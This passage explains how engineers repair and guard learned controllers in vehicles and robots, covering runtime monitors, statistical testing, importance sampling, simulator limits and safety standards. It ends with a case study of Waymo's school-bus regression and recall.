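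For unforeseen failures, a guard's advantage over repair depends on what its monitor measures. A monitor that calculates whether the car can still stop before an obstacle works regardless of why the controller accelerated. But a monitor trained on images of known failures misses much the same failures as a network retrained on those images. The TaxiNet monitor described earlier, which had trouble with yellow runway lines, is an example.

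Monitors vary widely in how long they take to run. *ReAP* (2026), a study of failure monitors for robots, lists times from about 10 to 776 milliseconds for different methods, compared with 67 milliseconds for the robot policy itself. A slow monitor may be acceptable for a robot folding a cloth but not for one that is about to fall over. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), when the robot received the strongest pushes, the monitor predicted a fall with high confidence only 0.58 seconds, on average, before the robot's torso hit the ground.

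Switching that humanoid to a balancing policy after an alarm reduced failures most when its walking policy had very noisy or missing sensor data. This is a good argument for guarding prototypes, which fail often and change every week. It also fits the earlier calculation that interventions are more worthwhile when the controller is less reliable.

Guards can also leave a vehicle stuck, as described earlier. To prevent this, *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the controller and the guard together instead of adding the guard at the end. In simulated obstacle avoidance, this could remove places where the guarded system got stuck, without letting it leave the safe set. The method is limited to systems with linear equations of motion.

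Neither remedy is clearly better when the goal is a safety proof. Certified repair can produce a small controller that is provably safe in a model of the vehicle, and a guard can provide the same assurance for a large network if the fallback is sound. In both cases, the real vehicle may behave differently from the model. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring a proof's assumptions while the vehicle operates.

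An example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The proof that it will not hit anything assumes that its sonar readings are accurate to within a certain error and that it responds to commands as the model predicts. Murky water could break the first assumption and a strong current the second. The monitor would estimate how likely each assumption is to hold, taking into account which ones currently matter. For example, once the sonar has detected an obstacle, the risk of missing that obstacle no longer matters. This is a proposal without experimental results, but it gives engineers a reason to keep a monitor even after a certified repair.

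Some failures cannot be prevented by repairing or guarding the controller. In the earlier braking example, neither a better controller nor a fallback could have stopped the car within 40 m on a wet road, and only a lower speed limit worked.

### How many failures remain after both?

Engineers can use both remedies, but the benefits do not simply add up. Suppose that a controller fails in 10% of runs. A monitor catches 95% of the failures in time, and the fallback succeeds in 80% of the cases it takes over. The share of runs that still fail is

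10% × (1 − 0.95 × 0.80) = 2.4%.

Now suppose that a repair reduces the controller's failures to 6%, but the old monitor catches only 70% of the failures that are left. The share becomes

6% × (1 − 0.70 × 0.80) = 2.64%.

The controller has improved greatly, but the whole system fails slightly more often than before. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 runs.

| | Controller fails | Monitor catches | Fallback saves | Failures left |
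|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard only | 1,000 | 950 | 760 | 240 |
| Repair only | 600 | – | – | 600 |
| Repair with the old monitor | 600 | 420 | 336 | 264 |
| Repair with a rebuilt monitor | 600 | 570 | 456 | 144 |

The old monitor missed only 50 of the original failures but now misses 180, so at least 130 of those 180 must be new failures or old ones that now look different to the monitor. If the repair had only removed failures and left the rest unchanged, the monitor would still catch at least 550 of the 600, and the system would be safer than before. With these numbers, the repair makes the whole system safer only if the old monitor catches more than 75% of the remaining failures.

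Engineers should therefore rebuild or at least retest the monitor after every repair. For TaxiNet, rebuilding means repeating the 15-hour tube computation for each runway and then retraining the monitor. Engineers could save some of that time by reusing the simulator's images, since the view from a given position does not depend on the controller.

Cao and colleagues retrained the controller and the danger score together in one simulated system. Unsafe runs fell from 42.9% to 0.04%, and the alarms disappeared. In another system, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs although none became unsafe. The danger score was out of date because the researchers had added a disturbance to the system. Retraining the score alone removed all the alarms, so in that system the guard needed repair rather than the controller.

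The guard may also need new limits when the vehicle itself changes. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) describes a procedure that first updates the shield's limits to match the changed system. The policy then either trains for another 200,000 steps to adapt to the new shield or trains from scratch for two million.

The fallback's 80% success rate is hard to measure correctly. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran a robot policy three times from each random seed without any intervention, and the outcomes differed for 39% to 60% of the seeds. Some runs that a fallback appears to rescue would therefore have succeeded anyway. The calculation also leaves out harm done by false alarms. If the guard turned 0.5% of the repaired controller's 9,400 successful runs into failures, it would add 47 failures.

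### Turning interventions into repairs

Each time a guard intervenes, it records a situation that the controller handled badly and a command that was probably better. Failed runs alone do not provide such examples. In the Neural Simplex Architecture experiment described earlier, these examples were much more useful than further ordinary training.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, show that it matters how the controller learns from them. Their safety controller uses a model of the vehicle to look several steps ahead. It lets the neural network's command through if some safe sequence of commands could follow it, and otherwise substitutes its own. The simplest way to repair the network is to copy the result:

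1. Run the network and the safety controller together, and record every state and the command that the vehicle carried out.
2. Train the network to give those commands in those states.
3. Repeat until the safety controller no longer intervenes in a batch of runs.

The drawback is that the network also learns to drive like the safety controller, which accounts for safety but not speed or comfort. Zhou and colleagues therefore added another stage that adjusts the safe runs, bringing the commands closer to those the original network would have given, as long as the vehicle stays safe. The network then trains on the adjusted runs.

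Both methods were tested on a simulated car that was supposed to drive around a roundabout at 8 m/s. A frictionless patch of road made the car skid out of its lane, and it had to return within five seconds. The original network did not manage this, but the other three versions did.

| Version | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from the middle of the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m |
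| Original network with safety controller | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m |
| Repaired by copying | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m |
| Repaired with adjusted runs | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m |

The guarded car slowed almost to a standstill, and the network that copied it learned to slow down somewhat too. The network trained on the adjusted runs stayed closest to the middle of the lane and kept its speed almost as well as the original.

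When the slippery patch was removed, the network that had learned by copying cut across the inner edge of the lane, probably because it had learned to steer inwards at that spot. The other repaired network stayed in its lane. This test covered only one roundabout, but it is a clear example of a regression that came from the guard's corrections.

The repair also reduced the guard's computation, because the repaired network triggers the safety controller less often. In an emergency, though, the safety controller's calculation still takes as long as before. It took 390 milliseconds on average, while the network needed 0.3 milliseconds to choose a command. The car needs a new command every 30 milliseconds, so the calculation was 13 times too slow for a real car.

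Other researchers have the guard intervene during the original training, so that the controller learns to work with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same guard in training and in operation, and the controller learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use the guard only in training, where it corrects unsafe commands. The reward also encourages the controller to choose commands that need no correction. Their humanoid robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a guard, which saves computing time on a robot with limited computing power.

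Removing the guard requires a lot of confidence in the repair. Zhou and colleagues stopped copying when the safety controller had not intervened in a batch of ten driving runs. From ten such runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the network needs help in fewer than about 26% of runs. Keeping the guard has little downside if it rarely intervenes, and its next intervention would provide another training example.

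## How can one tell whether the system has become safer?

After repairing a controller or adding a guard, engineers usually rerun the counterexamples that prompted the change. If any still fail, the change did not work. Passing all of them gives little evidence about other failures, because engineers designed the change around those cases.

Old counterexamples are more useful when altered slightly. Warner and colleagues changed the cut-in distance by 5 m in either direction and, without further training, reran the adversary that had learned to crash the commercial truck in simulation. It caused a collision in all 200 runs. Running this adversary at the altered distances against a repaired planner would quickly expose a repair that worked only at the original distance.

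A new search may find nothing because it was weak, as happened with the steam condenser in the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP, the competition for search tools. Engineers can check a search by running it on a copy of the system with a deliberately planted fault. Suppose it finds the fault in six of ten attempts. Three attempts would then all miss an equally well-hidden fault about 6% of the time (0.4³), so three searches that find nothing are fairly good evidence that no such fault exists. If the search never finds the planted fault, its failure to find faults in the new version is almost no evidence that the new version is safer.

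### What to test after a change

A sound evaluation needs three kinds of test because each can reveal something that the others miss:

- **Fresh cases drawn from the expected conditions** give an estimate of how often the changed system fails. Nobody may have used these cases for training, repair or choosing an alarm threshold.
- **A new search aimed at the changed system** looks for failures too rare to turn up in random cases. It has to run with any guard switched on.
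- **Cases that the old version passed** reveal regressions.

Running the old and new versions in the same conditions helps reveal failures that the repair introduced. Suppose the old version fails in 50 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 30. The repair may have fixed 20 cases and broken none, or fixed 45 and broken 25. The new version fails in 30 cases either way, but an engineer would want to look at the 25 new failures before releasing the software. If the simulator has its own randomness, each case needs several runs, because a single changed result may be due to chance.

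The tests also have to measure whether the vehicle can complete its driving tasks. Otherwise a car that has become too cautious to overtake will look like a success.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each run. The chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If no run fails, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. After a thousand runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

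This explains how the Car2D controller could pass 1,000 random runs before an analysis flagged a possible violation. Similarly, the commercial truck's 2,000 random runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.15% in that scenario, and the later searches showed that the rate is not zero. The 0.15% figure does not apply to real roads, because Warner and colleagues assumed the largest sensor errors that a sensor specification would permit instead of measuring the truck's own. A truck with better sensors should crash less often.

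The rule fails if the runs are not independent. Ten nearly identical runs on each of 100 road layouts are closer to 100 independent runs than to 1,000, and 100 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%.

Passing a test is not reliable evidence of safety if engineers test many versions and report only the best one. Suppose they make 20 versions, each of which fails 3% of the time. Any one version has only a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one of them does is 62%. The best version therefore needs a second test on new cases.

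Estimating a failure rate takes far more runs than setting an upper limit. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the usual rule that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% requires about 10ʳ⁺² random runs, enough to produce about 100 failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 runs would therefore need a million runs, which would take nine months on the drone simulator mentioned earlier, at 24 seconds per run.

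### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in normal operation and q(x) their probability in the tests. The estimated failure rate from N test runs is

(1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · F(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. The weight w makes a failure count for less if the tester has made its conditions more common.

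Suppose a car fails in 5% of foggy drives and never in clear weather, and 1% of drives are foggy. The true failure rate is 0.05%, so 1,000 random runs would most likely contain zero or one failure. The table shows what to expect if the tester makes half of the 1,000 runs foggy.

| Weather | Share of normal drives | Share of test runs | Weight | Failures | Failures × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
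| Fog | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Clear | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 0.5 by 1,000 gives 0.05%, the correct rate. Random testing would need about 50,000 runs to produce 25 failures.

The method's weak point is that q usually comes from a search, which can miss failures. Suppose the car also fails whenever the sun is very low, which happens on 0.2% of drives. The true failure rate is then 0.25%. But the search never found this failure, and the resulting q includes low sun in only one run in 100,000. In 99% of evaluations with 1,000 runs, low sun never comes up, and the estimate stays near 0.05%, five times too low. In most of the others it comes up once, with a weight of 200, and the estimate jumps to about 20%. The method is still right on average, but that doesn't help an engineer who carries out only one evaluation. When low sun never comes up, the calculated margin of error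 is also too small, because it comes from the same runs.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on rare failures of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It can ruin an estimate even when the tests produce many failures. The adversary that crashed the truck in nearly every run would be a poor choice of q because it kept repeating one pattern.

One precaution is to draw some of the tests, perhaps a tenth, from normal conditions. No weight can then exceed 10, so one unexpected result cannot change the estimate as much. Low sun would still be absent from about four in five evaluations of 1,000 runs, so this precaution does not replace a varied search. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for the number of runs actually carried out, not just for infinitely many.

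### A crash rate for open-source driving software

The most complete recent example comes from Mcity, a test facility at the University of Michigan. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town in which other drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle, as people do. At each step, the program identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, while the rest of the traffic behaves normally. A run's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If a driver would normally cut in once in 10,000 such moments and the program raises that to one in ten, each cut-in multiplies the run's weight by 0.001.

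*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimates a rate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. During the tests, the software also stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, a fault its developers then corrected.

The estimate depends on realistic traffic. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, but this match is limited evidence of realism because the researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to fit real crash statistics. They also judged which manoeuvres were dangerous by how a human driver would cope with them. A manoeuvre that people handle easily but Autoware does not would therefore come up less often than it should, which can cause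 under-coverage. Such errors hardly matter when the difference from human drivers is a thousandfold, but they would matter a great deal for a system close to human performance.

Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware something like a driving test of 14 skills, with between 33 and 99 cases for each skill whose results they list in detail. Autoware passed six. One collision was enough to fail a skill, so Autoware failed both the unprotected left turn, where it collided in under 3% of cases, and reacting to a pedestrian away from a crossing, where it collided in 79%. It passed the cut-in test partly by overreacting, which it did in 81% of cases.

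Results from predefined scenarios show what to repair, but they cannot be averaged into a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on the simulator used at Mcity, points out that these scenarios do not appear in tests in the same proportions as on the road.

### When the simulator is wrong

All these calculations concern a simulated vehicle. A simulator can produce failures that would not occur in the real system, for example by drawing a runway marking more brightly than a real camera would record it. Engineers then waste effort on a repair that may make the real system worse.

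Missed failures are more dangerous. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that simulators can match overall statistics and still miss fatal crashes, partly because testers vary physical conditions independently. Suppose slippery roads, poor visibility and late braking each occur on 1% of drives. If they were independent, all three would coincide once in a million drives. But heavy rain can cause all three, so they may coincide closer to once in a thousand drives. A tester who samples them independently will almost never see the combination.

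Repairs can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. The car in an earlier example needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. Retraining might teach it to brake exactly 50 m from an obstacle, which works every time if simulated brakes respond instantly. If real brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 6 m and crashes. More tests in the same simulator cannot reveal this. Engineers can vary the brake delay during the repair, but they still have to compare the simulator with hardware.

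Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared simulated and real outcomes in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which was separate from the TaxiNet study. They searched a simulator for cases in which a car running Apollo endangered a pedestrian, then repeated a selection of simulated cases, both safe and unsafe, on a test track with a real car and a dummy. About 60% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and over 90% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. Including the safe cases was important because repeating only the simulated failures can show which ones don't happen in reality, but can't reveal real failures that the simulation missed.

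Comparing simulation with reality is easier with robot arms. The altered USB plugs that Goel and colleagues found in simulation were about as hard for the real arm to insert as for the simulated one. By contrast, the RADIUM model car's original controller failed far more often in reality than in simulation.

Liu and colleagues tested two cars at the Mcity track. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed both skill tests, one involving another vehicle and the other a pedestrian or similar road user. A Lincoln running Autoware did too little to avoid risky situations. They meant these tests to show that the method works with real cars, and ran too few to check the simulated crash rate.

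### What the standards ask for

Two standards require companies that follow them to carry out this cycle. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera system mistakes a side marking for the centreline. Developers must look for conditions that trigger such hazards, change the design or restrict where the vehicle operates, and test again. They must also present evidence that the remaining risk from unknown conditions is acceptable, and keep watching for new triggering conditions after release.

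UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The company has to update the argument when the software changes or when experience on the road contradicts it. Neither standard prescribes a particular search algorithm or a number of test runs without a failure. Liu and colleagues criticise both for concentrating on the vehicle's own functions instead of its behaviour among other road users.

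### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis provide a public record of what can happen after a repair. On 22 September 2025, one in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, given that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

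The fault was a regression caused by a software release of 20 August, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had a separate feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that, after the release, this feature began to make some cars that were waiting for a school bus drive on, because they determined that they were in its way.

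Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. After what it called "successful validation", it installed the new version on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and filed a formal recall in December. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

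The violations continued after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the school district in Austin, Texas, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo's statement, though some of those cars may still have been waiting for the new version. In early December, Waymo tested two cars for four hours with seven of the district's buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director as saying that two or three more violations followed. The total had reached 24 by mid-January.

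That is five more in roughly five school weeks, allowing for holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, five or fewer would happen by chance about 24% of the time, so these figures do not show whether the remedy reduced the rate.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary findings of the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles driven by people also passed the bus. A test that replayed the autumn failures could have passed without involving the remote assistant, who acted as the fallback in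 this case.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not yet reached a conclusion.

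The rate of Waymo's school bus incidents may have fallen even though most of those NHTSA counted came after the software fix. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while NHTSA kept its first investigation open for almost a year afterwards. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 50, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by nearly three-quarters. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for its tests and simulations and for how often each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate the rate of incidents per encounter. But according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate that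 rate.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Audacy reported that the accident investigator is still examining a 25 March incident in Austin. The lack of citations is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the violations. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and the safety researcher Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that similar incidents probably go unseen where buses have none.
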